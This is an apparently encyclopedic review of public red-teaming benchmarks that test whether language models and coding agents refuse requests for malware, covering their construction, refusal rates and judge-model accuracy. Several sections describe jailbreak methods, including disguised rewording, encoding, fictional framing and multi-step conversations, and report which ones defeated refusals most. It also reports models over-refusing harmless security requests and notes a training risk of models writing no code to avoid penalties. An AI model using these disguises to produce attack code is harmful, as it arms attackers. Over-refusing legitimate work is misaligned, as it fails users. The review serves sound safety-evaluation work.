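# Open red-teaming datasets for malicious code generation

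## The gap that Hugging Face described in 2023

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write working computer programs from a description in ordinary words. Some people ask them for attack tools. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and researchers test that training by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can measure and fix the weakness. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what it was trained to refuse. To test many models in the same way, researchers use a prompt dataset, a fixed, published collection of test requests.

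In February 2023, there was no public dataset of prompts asking a model to write attack programs. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall (2023) pointed out this gap in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models*, a short survey of the then-young field on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The missing dataset comes first in the post's closing list of work still to do. A later review supports their claim. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code requests, and the oldest dates from July 2023.

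### What the post argued

Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall described red-teaming as a form of evaluation that exposes the weaknesses behind a model's undesirable behaviour. They traced the idea to military wargames. They attributed the public failures of two Microsoft chatbots, Tay (2016) and Bing's Sydney, to too little red-teaming. They also used "jailbreaking" as a synonym for red-teaming, which is looser than the sense above.

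Hugging Face also distinguished red-teaming from adversarial attacks, a better-known kind of test in machine learning. Both aim to fool the model, but an adversarial input can be gibberish, such as a meaningless string of letters placed before a prompt to make the output worse, while a red-teaming prompt reads like a normal sentence. The distinction suits malicious code because an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning would try a plain request first. It soon became less clear. Young and Moody note that AdvBench, the July 2023 collection, came out alongside work on machine-generated strings that overcame refusals when attached to a plain request.

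The post argues for sharing datasets mainly because red-teaming is expensive. Finding a model's failures takes imagination, and searching the many places they could occur takes people and computing. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), who built one of the datasets the post recommends, estimated in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 and that the full cost was at least ten times that. Few small groups that release a model can afford such testing. Rajani and her co-authors argued that if universities, companies and governments pooled their test material, smaller organisations could still red-team their models before release. They added that nobody can know what a capable model will do in a bad situation without simulating that situation. By that reasoning, the lack of test requests for attack programs left outsiders with no common way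 to find out how models would respond to such requests.

### Why the existing datasets did not help

The post linked to three open datasets. None of them tests requests for attack programs, though the reason differs from one to the next.

Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogue is a collection of conversations in which people try to make a chatbot offensive. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, told crowdworkers to talk naturally with a bot while goading it into an unsafe reply. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people then checked the labels. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The researchers sorted the offensive language into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensive remarks. They had no category for requests to write a program. The bots would also have been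 little help with such requests, since the main one had learned small talk from Reddit threads, with replies of at most 128 word-pieces. The dataset remains useful for its original purpose, and *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists it among the development data for a shared evaluation of dialogue systems.

RealToxicityPrompts, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), contains sentence fragments rather than conversations. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and kept the first half as the prompt. The model under test continues the sentence, and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, scores the continuation. Given harmless prompts, the five models in the study had a 44% to 60% chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 tries. The dataset can therefore show that a model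 produces abuse unprovoked, but it can't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the prompts contain no requests. The detector is also designed to flag rude or disrespectful comments, so it would probably miss the source code of an attack tool.

Anthropic's red-team attempts come much closer. Ganguli and colleagues asked 324 crowdworkers to make AI assistants behave badly in open-ended conversations, and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. Many are requests that a model should decline, such as for help with weapons or drugs. The models had also been trained on some Python code, so a request for a program would have made sense. Yet the researchers saw no attack aimed at code generation. They give the example of a program for a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a server with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. Hugging Face cites this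 paper and uses the same example, so its remark about the gap very likely comes from there.

Ganguli and colleagues explained that their instructions never mentioned code because they wanted to leave room for creativity. They thought that more domain experts among the testers might have produced attacks involving code. Reviewers tagged only about 3% of the transcripts by topic, so the rest may include a few stray requests for malware, but not enough to build a test on.

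Automation did not solve the problem at the time. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the other study behind the post's list of findings, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another and scored the replies with a classifier for offensive content. Their method, which started from the Bot Adversarial Dialogue data, could find thousands of insults but would have missed working malware.

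### Two readings of "via code"

Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall wrote that there was no "open-source red-teaming dataset for code generation" that "attempts to jailbreak a model ...". This wording can be read in more than one way. Their two examples are programs that carry out a DDoS attack or a backdoor attack, which uses a hidden way into a system to avoid its normal login. On the reading these examples suggest, the code itself is the harmful product, and the tester asks for malware and checks whether the model supplies it.

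However, an earlier passage of the post says that telling a model to answer in code instead of natural language can bring out biases it has learned. The harm in that case is the prejudice, and the program is only its format. Safety training that works on ordinary prose may not work when the answer has to be a function or a script.

These ideas call for different datasets. To test code as a product, researchers need requests for many types of malware and a way to tell whether the resulting program is dangerous. To test code as a format, they need each harmful question in two versions, one with an answer in prose and one with an answer in code, so that any difference in refusals comes from the format alone.

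Later datasets mostly took up the first idea. Young and Moody even made it a requirement for their review, which includes only datasets that test whether models refuse requests for executable malicious software. Their one result that bears on format comes from their own unpublished benchmark, in which thirteen coding models almost always declined to explain a harmful topic in words but declined the matching request for code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The review's sentence on this is garbled, but the direction of the difference is clear. Outsiders cannot check the result until the benchmark is published. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of format, because a harmful program is a different thing from an explanation of how such programs work. A model might reasonably treat them differently, although one would expect it to be stricter with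 the program.

### Refusing a request and writing secure code

People also use "code security" for a separate problem, the security bugs in code that a model writes for honest users. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tests for both problems. One of its ordinary tasks is to write a C program that reads a CSV file. The request is harmless, but the model may use an old C function that copies text without checking that it fits, and so leave the program open to attack. The right response is to write the program carefully, and a refusal would be a failure.

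A model asked to write a backdoor should decline. Bugs in the backdoor hardly matter, and if anything they make it less dangerous. Young and Moody complain that the literature keeps conflating malicious requests with buggy code, and that many benchmarks described as testing "code security" measure only bugs. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a dataset of the CSV kind, however large, does nothing to fill the gap that the post describes.

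### Counting refusals

Researchers who test a model on malicious requests usually report its refusal rate, the share of requests that it declines. The compliance rate is the share that it fulfils. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also respond with something useless, such as an empty template. If a model declines 140 of 200 malicious requests, fulfils 45 and gives useless responses to the other 15, its refusal rate is 70% and its compliance rate is 22.5%. A researcher who counts every response except a refusal as a successful attack would report a success rate of 30% for the same responses.

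Researchers must first sort the models' answers, which is slow by hand when a study covers thousands of requests and a dozen models. The quickest substitute is to search for stock refusal phrases, but this fails when a model apologises and then complies, or when it plays along with a joke. Many researchers therefore use a judge model, a language model that reads each response and labels it according to written instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found judge models in 35, trained classifiers in 39, phrase matching in 14 and human annotators in 13, often in combination.

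The choice of evaluator can greatly change the measured success rate. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses, from two of Meta's Llama models, to eight automatic evaluators. The measured share of successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the older model as more than twice as vulnerable as the newer one and another found the reverse, while the human labels showed hardly any difference (4.2% against 5.0%). Some of the variation came from errors. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged dozens of refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. Some came from scoring rules. With a judge that gave marks from 1 to 5, counting every 3 as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

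A judge model with clear written criteria and a yes-or-no answer agreed best with the human labels. On the kappa scale, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.81 and the moderation tool scored 0.21. This is a good argument for judge models, although the human labels came from one person, the paper's first author.

Human raters also disagree with one another. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers score a sample of their attacks for success on a five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters, was 0.32 when they included the score of the person who had made the attack. The highest value was 0.55, when they counted only the reviewers' scores and treated success as a yes or no. Program code may be easier to judge, at least for raters who can read it. Wan and colleagues observe that an annotator with programming experience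 can judge whether a snippet would work, but may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is true.

### What a new dataset would have to offer

The post provides most of the criteria for judging later datasets. Hugging Face wanted open material so that a small developer could run the same requests as a large one. Gated access, where a dataset's owners approve each person who receives it, would partly meet that goal. There is an argument for gating, since Ganguli and colleagues conceded when they published their own attacks that others could use the data to train harmful models.

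To fill the gap, a dataset needs a usable number of requests for the DDoS tools and backdoors that the post named, which even a collection of thousands could lack. Scoring is harder to specify. The post only warns, in its list of past findings, that people seldom agree on what counts as a successful attack. The dataset should therefore come with a stated rule for success and some evidence that its labels, whether from people or a judge model, agree with those of careful human readers.

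The remaining test comes from another item on the post's list, the trade-off between evasiveness and helpfulness. A model that declines every request has a perfect refusal rate but is not helpful. Xu and colleagues noted in 2020 that a chatbot that always says it does not know how to respond will not offend anyone, but people will not want to talk to it. To catch this, a dataset needs harmless requests that resemble the malicious ones, which can be used to measure the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) added such a check, using legitimate but borderline questions about security. Many programming requests are borderline. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a script that encrypts someone's home directory, which can protect the owner's privacy or form part of a ransomware attack, and the code may be the same in both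 cases.

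## The first open collections: CyberSecEval and RMCBench

Five months after the Hugging Face post, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) released AdvBench, a dataset that includes more than a hundred requests for malicious programs, though they built it as a standard set of harmful instructions for testing an automated jailbreak. It covers misinformation, discrimination, dangerous advice and cybercrime, among other themes. Their paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reports 500 instructions, but the released file has 520.

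About a quarter of AdvBench's instructions ask for code. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) used five judge models to separate requests for a working program from requests for information, and kept 129 of the instructions as requests for code. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), they replaced four of the five judge models and counted 123 requests for code, 393 requests for information, and four instructions on which the judges reached no majority. AdvBench has no such labels and no list of malware types.

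This makes a score for the whole set hard to interpret. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the instructions when Zou and colleagues tested it without a jailbreak. If a quarter of the instructions ask for code, GPT-4 may have written about a third of the programs and refused everything else, or it may have written no programs.

### Rival claims to be first

Three later datasets could each be called the first of their kind. Meta released one of them, CyberSecEval, in December 2023. Bhatt and colleagues compared it with earlier code security benchmarks and found that only theirs tested whether a model would help an attacker. The others looked for bugs in code written for honest users. But CyberSecEval also counts useful advice as help, so it is not purely a test of malicious code.

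MCGTest, from August 2024, has 406 requests, all for code. In *MCGMark*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it the first prompt dataset designed specifically for malicious code generation, which is defensible if AdvBench and CyberSecEval don't count as specific to that purpose. They collected 129 examples of malware that people had made with language models and 395 from popular malware repositories on GitHub. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they wrote one request for each remaining function. They report 72 functions from the first source and 369 from the second, which adds up to 441 rather than 406, possibly because some functions appeared in both.

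Ning and colleagues built MCGTest because they needed malicious code on which to test a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's output that would let a provider trace a program back to the user who requested it. They did not build it to measure refusals. They promised to release the data after the paper was accepted, and it is now public.

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) followed MCGMark in the same year, and five people worked on both projects. The paper calls RMCBench the first benchmark of models' ability to resist malicious code generation and says no earlier research had evaluated this ability. That claim goes too far, because CyberSecEval had measured something very similar the year before. The paper cites MCGMark but neither CyberSecEval nor AdvBench.

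RMCBench is arguably the first dataset in which every request is for malicious code and the main result is a refusal rate. The judge models in *Code as a Weapon* classed all 473 requests as asking for code. CyberSecEval was the first large public test of whether models help with cyberattacks, and it was released closer to the date of the post than RMCBench was.

### How CyberSecEval works

The attack requests in CyberSecEval follow MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Security engineers with experience of staging attacks first wrote three types of sentence fragment (an opening, a context and a reference to an attack technique), which the team joined in every possible combination. The team then used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite the sentences, adding variety and complexity. The final set has 100 requests for each of ten ATT&CK categories.

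Bhatt and colleagues wanted to know whether safety training holds up against openly malicious requests, but some of the prompt fragments they print are less openly malicious. In these, the user writes as a researcher or security tester and asks for a harmless example of the technique. An honest professional might write the same thing, so it is not obvious that a model should refuse.

The researchers collected three responses to each request but did not run any of the code. A phrase matcher identified refusals. For every other response, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated a description of what the response would mean for an attack. A second model, CodeLlama-13b, then used the response and the description to classify whether an attacker would find the response helpful. To count as helpful, a response had to address the request and contribute significantly to the task, with either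 code or guidance.

The seven models in the study came from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average they complied with 53% of the requests (52% in one passage of the paper). The Code Llama models, which Meta had trained further on programming, complied more often than the Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the Code Llama models were better at the tasks and perhaps had received less safety training. The score cannot separate these explanations, because a model that tries to help but produces something useless gets the same mark as one that refuses. Some of the Llama 2 models' lower compliance may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than caution.

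Models helped most with finding and surveying possible targets, which network administrators also do, and least with hiding on a compromised system or running hostile code there.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Bhatt and colleagues checked the automatic scoring by reading 465 randomly chosen responses. They found that 94% of the responses it marked as helpful to an attacker were helpful (its precision), and that it caught 84% of all the helpful responses (its recall).

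These figures allow a rough correction. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge would mark 530 as helpful, and about 498 of those (94%) would actually be helpful. Since the judge finds only 84% of the helpful responses, the true number is about 498 / 0.84, or 593. The seven models therefore probably complied with about 59% of the requests rather than 53%.

This assumes that the human readers were right and that the precision and recall in their sample hold for the full set of responses. The same correction would not work for a much more cautious model, because precision depends on how many of the responses are helpful. In the example, the judge wrongly marks 32 of the 407 unhelpful responses as helpful, or about 8%. Suppose it makes errors at the same rates with a model that helps attackers only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, it would find 84 of the 100 helpful ones and wrongly mark about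 70 of the other 900, so it would report a compliance rate of 15% and overstate compliance instead of understating it.

Meta's instructions for running the test, *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, let users choose their own judge model, and the example command uses GPT-3.5-turbo. The published precision and recall do not apply to that choice, so anyone who uses a different judge would need to check that judge's accuracy.

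### The missing category

The Hugging Face post named backdoors and denial-of-service tools, but only backdoors clearly fit CyberSecEval's categories. Young and Moody list the ten categories as reconnaissance, discovery, execution, privilege escalation, persistence, evasion, lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. A backdoor fits under persistence, which covers ways of keeping access to a system. Denial of service belongs to Impact, an ATT&CK category not on the list. A few of the 1,000 requests may still involve such an attack, but nobody could calculate a refusal rate for denial-of-service tools from the published categories.

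The second version, *CyberSecEval 2*, did not fix this. It added 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run the programs it writes. The introduction gives denial of service as an example of such misuse, but none of the five categories covers it by name. The closest is "reflected attacks", in which the interpreter sends malicious traffic to other systems. Models complied with 13% to 47% of the interpreter requests. Again, a judge model read the code, but nobody ran it.

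### False refusals and later versions

The most useful addition in *CyberSecEval 2* was a test of the false refusal rate. Bhatt and his co-authors wrote harmless requests that might look suspicious, on a range of security topics including defence. Requests to scan a network for open ports are a typical hard case, since both administrators and attackers run such scans.

Several models refused fewer than 15% of these harmless requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. It had also declined nearly as many attack requests as the best models, so a test with only malicious requests would have made it look like one of the safer choices. Yet most people with an ordinary security question would have found it useless.

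The researchers repeated the attack test in March and April 2024 with Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Average compliance was 28%, down from 52%. They took this as a sign that the industry was paying more attention to the problem, because models are unlikely to refuse technical requests outright without specific training. That is plausible, but the two averages come from different groups of models, so the drop does not measure any one model's progress.

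Later versions moved further from testing whether a model will write malware on request. According to Meta's documentation, the third version tested visual prompt injection (instructions hidden in images), deceptive emails aimed at particular people, and attacks that a model carries out on its own. The fourth added tests of how well models help defenders, and Meta applied it to Llama 4 and to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It is unclear whether Meta still maintains the suite as of late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation for the testing framework Inspect, includes all 1,000 of the original requests.

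### How RMCBench works

Chen and colleagues started from real malware instead of a catalogue of techniques. They found 392 repositories of malicious code on GitHub, each with at least 200 stars (a measure of popularity), and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the programs did. Two authors then checked the summaries and removed irrelevant ones and duplicates. This gave them 182 text-to-code requests, which describe a program in words. Of these, 80 use an openly malicious term such as "virus" or "attack", and 102 only describe what the program should do.

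Another 100 text-to-code requests each combine one of the 102 descriptions with one of 78 jailbreak templates from a public website. They were drawn at random from the 7,956 possible combinations and bring the text-to-code total to 282.

The remaining 191 requests are code-to-code, which means they supply malicious code for the model to work on. They are based on 91 source files that did not depend on other files. In 91 of the requests, the task is to translate a whole program into another programming language. In the other 100, it is to complete a program with a part missing.

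RMCBench covers denial of service better than CyberSecEval does. RMCBench takes its categories from Microsoft's classification of malware and adds one for network attacks because these were so common in the data. The main example throughout the paper is a flood attack, a form of denial of service. Backdoors have no category of their own, though some of the trojan horses and rootkits probably contain them.

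GPT-4, which was also one of the models under test, sorted the models' 5,203 responses into refusals, harmful responses and useless ones. When two of the authors labelled 269 responses by hand, GPT-4's labels matched theirs for all 60 refusals and 168 of the 171 harmful responses, but only 9 of the 38 useless ones. It had labelled most of the other useless responses as harmful. Chen and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 96.2%, but their own counts come to 237 correct labels out of 269, or 88%. These errors have little effect on the refusal rate, since GPT-4 counted 65 refusals and the authors counted 60. The share of harmful responses is less reliable, since GPT-4 counted 195 and the authors counted 171.

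### What the eleven models did

On average, the eleven models refused 40.36% of the text-to-code requests, 11.52% of the code-to-code requests, and 28.71% of requests overall. The table gives the refusal rates that Chen and colleagues reported for each model, in per cent.

| Model | Text-to-code | Code-to-code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 68.79 | 19.37 | 48.84 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 65.96 | 12.04 | 44.19 |
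| Llama-3-8B | 56.38 | 24.61 | 43.55 |
| Mpt-7B | 44.33 | 33.51 | 39.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55.67 | 12.57 | 38.27 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 53.90 | 8.90 | 35.73 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 48.58 | 4.19 | 30.66 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 29.43 | 2.09 | 18.39 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 10.99 | 4.71 | 8.46 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.67 | 3.66 | 4.86 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 4.26 | 1.05 | 2.96 |
| Average | 40.36 | 11.52 | 28.71 |

The models behind these scores all date from 2022 to 2024. Nine of them are small open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because the researchers could not run open models with more than 20 billion. The CyberSecEval results are also old, and neither set of scores is evidence about the models that people use in late 2026.

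CodeLlama-13B refused less often than Llama-2-13B, the general model of the same size, which is consistent with what Bhatt and colleagues had found. But DeepSeek-Coder-7B, another coding model, had the second-highest refusal rate of the eleven models, so training on code does not necessarily make a model more compliant.

The models refused 60.80% of the requests that used an openly malicious term but only 28.43% of those that merely described the program. Surprisingly, they refused more of the jailbreak requests (36.18%) than of the plain descriptions. Most of the jailbreak templates targeted ChatGPT-3.5, and its refusal rate fell from 22.55% to 4%. But six of the other models refused more often with a template, perhaps because the template itself looked suspicious.

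The reason the models refused so few code-to-code requests is less clear. Chen and colleagues think that understanding code takes up more of a model's attention and leaves less for safety. They also say that refusals become rarer as the supplied code gets longer. However, their percentages for the different lengths add up to 100 for each task, so they must be shares of all refusals rather than refusal rates. Without the number of requests of each length, these shares can't show a trend.

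The tasks may explain part of the difference. Someone who asks for a translation already has the malware. In most completion requests, the missing part is short (3.8 lines on average) and may be harmless by itself, but the scoring rule counts any completion as a failure to refuse. That rule is reasonable for a strict test because the finished program is malicious, but it makes a low code-to-code score weaker evidence of danger than a low score on requests to write malware from scratch.

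### Why the overall figure depends on the mix

The overall refusal rate of 28.71% is a weighted mean, in which each type of request counts in proportion to its number:

(282 × 40.36 + 191 × 11.52) / 473 = 28.71

If RMCBench had equal numbers of text-to-code and code-to-code requests, the same models would have an average refusal rate of (40.36 + 11.52) / 2, or about 26%. With only the 80 requests that use openly malicious terms, the average would be 60.80%. The ranking also depends on the mix. With equal numbers of text-to-code and code-to-code requests, Llama-3-8B would refuse about 40.5% and overtake DeepSeek-Coder-7B, at 39%, for second place.

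JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents, changed the mix by using only the 182 text-to-code requests without jailbreak templates. That change alone makes results from the subset incomparable with the 28.71%, and the models and scoring also differ. RMCBench also has no harmless requests, so it cannot measure false refusals.

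## Disguised requests, conversations and coding agents

CyberSecEval and RMCBench mostly send a model one message and score the text of its reply. Real attackers can reword a failed request or break it into smaller questions. Many programmers also now use coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and edit code over several steps. An attacker using one might get a finished program instead of a code sample to copy. Four datasets from 2024 and 2025 test these situations.

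### The same request in eleven disguises

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies how much disguising a request for malicious code helps it succeed. Experts on the team wrote 320 requests for malicious programs, and the researchers disguised each one in eleven ways, using jailbreak methods from earlier papers. The resulting dataset, MalwareBench, has 3,520 requests. Some disguises reword the request in innocent language, some place it in a fictional or technical setting, and others encode it. The study covers 29 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the 29 date from 2023 to early 2025.

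In their abstract, Li and colleagues report that the average refusal rate fell from 60.93% for direct requests to 39.92% for disguised ones. Their results tables show a smaller fall. The direct rate there is 61.12% and covers only twelve of the models, while the disguised rate is 49.65% and covers all 29. The same twelve models refused about 53% of the disguised requests, so their refusal rate fell by about 8 percentage points, not 21. The 49.65% and 53% figures are averages over three judge models. With GPT-4o as the only judge, the fall is about 12 points.

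The effect also varied between models. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from 54% to 34%, but Llama 3.3 refused more of the disguised requests (40%) than of the direct ones (25%). Across all 29 models, the most effective disguise replaced incriminating words with harmless ones and brought the refusal rate down to 32%. With the least effective disguise, the models refused 73% of requests.

MalwareBench, unlike CyberSecEval, has a separate category for denial of service. The models refused 71% of the disguised requests in this category, compared with 38% of those for programs that steal information.

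To check the judges, three experts labelled 300 responses. A refusal scored 0, and other responses scored from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (detailed instructions with well-developed code). GPT-4o matched the experts on whether the model had refused in about 90% of cases, on which half of the quality scale the response belonged in for 80%, and on the exact score in only 68%. The other two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, matched the exact score in 53% and 40% of cases. Li and colleagues don't report kappa, an omission that Young and Moody found in all thirteen collections they reviewed.

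The measured refusal rate for the disguised requests also varied by judge. It was 45% with GPT-4o, 41% with Llama 3.3 and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini had missed many of the non-refusals in the expert check, so it is odd that the headline average gives it the same weight as GPT-4o.

The quality scores measure how useful the answers were. CodeGen, a very small model, refused 55% of the disguised requests, while the 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama refused 77%. Their average scores were still almost the same (0.57 and 0.46 out of 4) because CodeGen's answers were mostly irrelevant. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.45 overall and about 3.7 when it did not refuse.

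### Requests spread over a conversation

A disguised request reaches the model in one message. *MOCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) also tested conversations that split a harmful task into as many as five smaller ones. Each step may look harmless, but together the steps produce a malicious program.

MOCHA covers 13 types of malware, including backdoors and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). DeepSeek-R1 generated 1,821 plain requests, 5,430 single-message jailbreaks and 3,601 conversations. The researchers checked more than 100 of the plain requests and all of both test sets by hand. Each test set has 200 examples, and one contains only requests for logic bombs, malicious code that stays dormant until a chosen event.

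Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. Averaged over the two test sets, refusal rates ranged from 13.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 54.5% (Amazon Nova Pro) for closed models, and from 2.5% (Stable Code 3B) to 49.0% (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B) for open models. Conversations were much harder to recognise than single-message jailbreaks. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower for conversations, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's was 54 points lower.

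These low rates partly reflect strict scoring. Zhou and colleagues counted any assistance as a failure, even a partial answer or an explanation without code. It is also unclear when a model should refuse. An honest programmer might make the first few requests in a conversation, and they think a model should step in only once the malicious intent is evident. They labelled each turn by how suspicious the conversation had become. These labels could be used to check the timing of refusals, but the overall refusal rate doesn't account for timing. On the other hand, a real attacker could adapt to the model's replies, while MOCHA's conversations follow a fixed script.

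### Using the requests to train safer models

MOCHA also includes a training set of 10,084 examples. Zhou and colleagues used it to fine-tune nine small open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary coding tasks so the models would keep their programming skills.

The average refusal rate on the two test sets rose from 22% to 48%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B improved from 49.0% to 79.8%. The models also became better at refusing requests unlike those in the training set. Refusals rose from 17% to 40% for logic bombs, which were left out of the training, and from 30% to 52% on RMCBench.

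The models lost little coding ability. On two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, they solved an average of 62.2% at the first attempt, down from 63.1%. The smallest model lost the most, about 4 points. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure false refusals, which ordinary programming problems are unlikely to reveal. Their licence also prohibits commercial use, which limits the data's value to the small companies that Hugging Face had in mind.

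*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) did measure false refusals. The team, which included several of MOCHA's creators, assembled about 126,000 red-teaming prompts and trained a coding model on some of them. Around a third of the prompts request help with cyberattacks, and the rest are meant to elicit insecure code. In the first stage of training, the model learned from worked examples to check a request against written safety rules before answering. In the second, it practised on a wider range of tasks and received rewards for good responses.

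Liu and colleagues noticed that a model could learn to write no code at all, since an empty answer contains no security bugs. For the secure-coding tasks, they therefore gave the full reward only to secure code and a reward of 0.8 to a refusal.

Their main model, PurpCode-32B, responded safely to 99.2% of CyberSecEval's 1,000 attack requests. Two commercial models from spring 2025, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored above 99.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.8%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the test had become so easy that it no longer separated leading models. These results are not comparable with the 53% compliance that Bhatt and colleagues found in 2023, because Liu and colleagues used a more lenient judge and gave every model safety instructions.

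An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model gives little evidence that the training improved refusals. The model responded safely to 99.1% of the CyberSecEval attack requests before training and 96.2% afterwards. On attacks that university teams had devised in a competition, the figure rose from 96.1% to 96.8%. Helpfulness improved more clearly. The model answered 97.9% of CyberSecEval's harmless security requests after training, up from 90.1%. Its coding scores changed by less than 3 points.

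Liu and colleagues also trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with another method, SafeCoder. The resulting model had the best score on the attack requests, at 99.5%, but answered only 26.3% of the harmless ones.

PurpCode-32B was weaker in conversations. It resisted 88% of one type of multi-turn attack, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the second stage of training used only single messages.

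### When the agent runs the code

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RedCode*, tested coding agents with two different sets of prompts. The larger set has 4,050 cases in which the user asks the agent to carry out a risky operation, such as deleting a system file or installing software from an untrusted website. The cases cover 25 scenarios, and the user supplies either code or a description in words. The danger in these cases is mainly to the computer the agent works on. Some scenarios involve nothing worse than buggy code, such as a program that does not handle unexpected input, and it is hard to see why an agent should refuse to run it.

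The smaller set has 160 requests for harmful software, 20 in each of eight categories. One category covers DDoS attacks, and another covers backdoors, botnets and worms. Each request gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the agent has to write the rest. Only these 160 requests address the gap that Hugging Face described.

For the 4,050 execution cases, the agents worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated so that dangerous programs cannot damage anything outside it. A script then checked what had happened, for example whether the file was really gone, and recorded a refusal, a failed attempt or a successful attack. A judge that only read the agent's reply could easily confuse these outcomes. Some agents did not refuse but still did not cause the intended harm, because they explained the code instead of running it, wrongly decided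 that a web address was invalid, or "corrected" the code and so removed the danger.

An agent built on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, refused 19% of the cases when it received them as Python code, carried out 79%, and failed at about 2%. When it received them as short descriptions in words, it refused 10%, carried out 69%, and failed at about 21%. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that the agent was more dangerous with the descriptions, although it carried out fewer of them.

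For the 160 malware requests, which the sandbox checks do not cover, GPT-4 judged whether the program contained everything in the description. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, checked whether the program looked like malware. An agent built on GPT-4 refused 11% of the requests and wrote a complete program for 67%, but VirusTotal flagged only 6%. Guo and colleagues took the low detection rate as a sign that the models' malware was still much less malicious than human-written malware. That may be right, but antivirus products can also miss new harmful programs.

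Most models refused less often as agents than when they answered directly. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 87.5% to 30.6%, although the 2024 Claude Opus still refused 97% of the requests as an agent. The agents also completed more of the programs, but this comparison is not quite fair, because they could revise their work up to five times using scores and comments from GPT-4, which also graded the results.

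### From compliance to a working program

JAWS-Bench, which Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, introduced, goes further by running the malicious programs that agents write. It has three settings, which differ in what the agent finds in its workspace, the folder where it reads and saves files:

- In the first setting, the workspace is empty and the user supplies only one of the 182 RMCBench prompts.
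- In the second, the workspace holds one malicious file with a part missing, from RMCBench's 100 completion requests.
- In the third, it holds a malicious project of several files with one function missing. Saha and colleagues used a model without safety training to generate these projects, and kept 180 after automatic and manual checks.

Scoring had four stages. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked whether the agent had complied, then whether the result was harmful. An automated check then looked for syntax errors, which stop a computer from reading the code. Finally, another agent tried to run the program in a sandbox. A result had to pass each stage to reach the next, but every rate is a share of all requests, not just of those that passed the previous stage.

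The table gives the average rates in per cent.

| Workspace | Complied | Harmful result | No syntax errors | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60.5 | 57.8 | 52.3 | 27.2 |
| One file | 77.7 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| Several files | 84.0 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 31.3 |

The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and include GPT-4.1, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The first row covers seven models, and the other rows cover six. Without the seventh model, the empty-workspace rates would be 56% for compliance and 28% for programs that ran.

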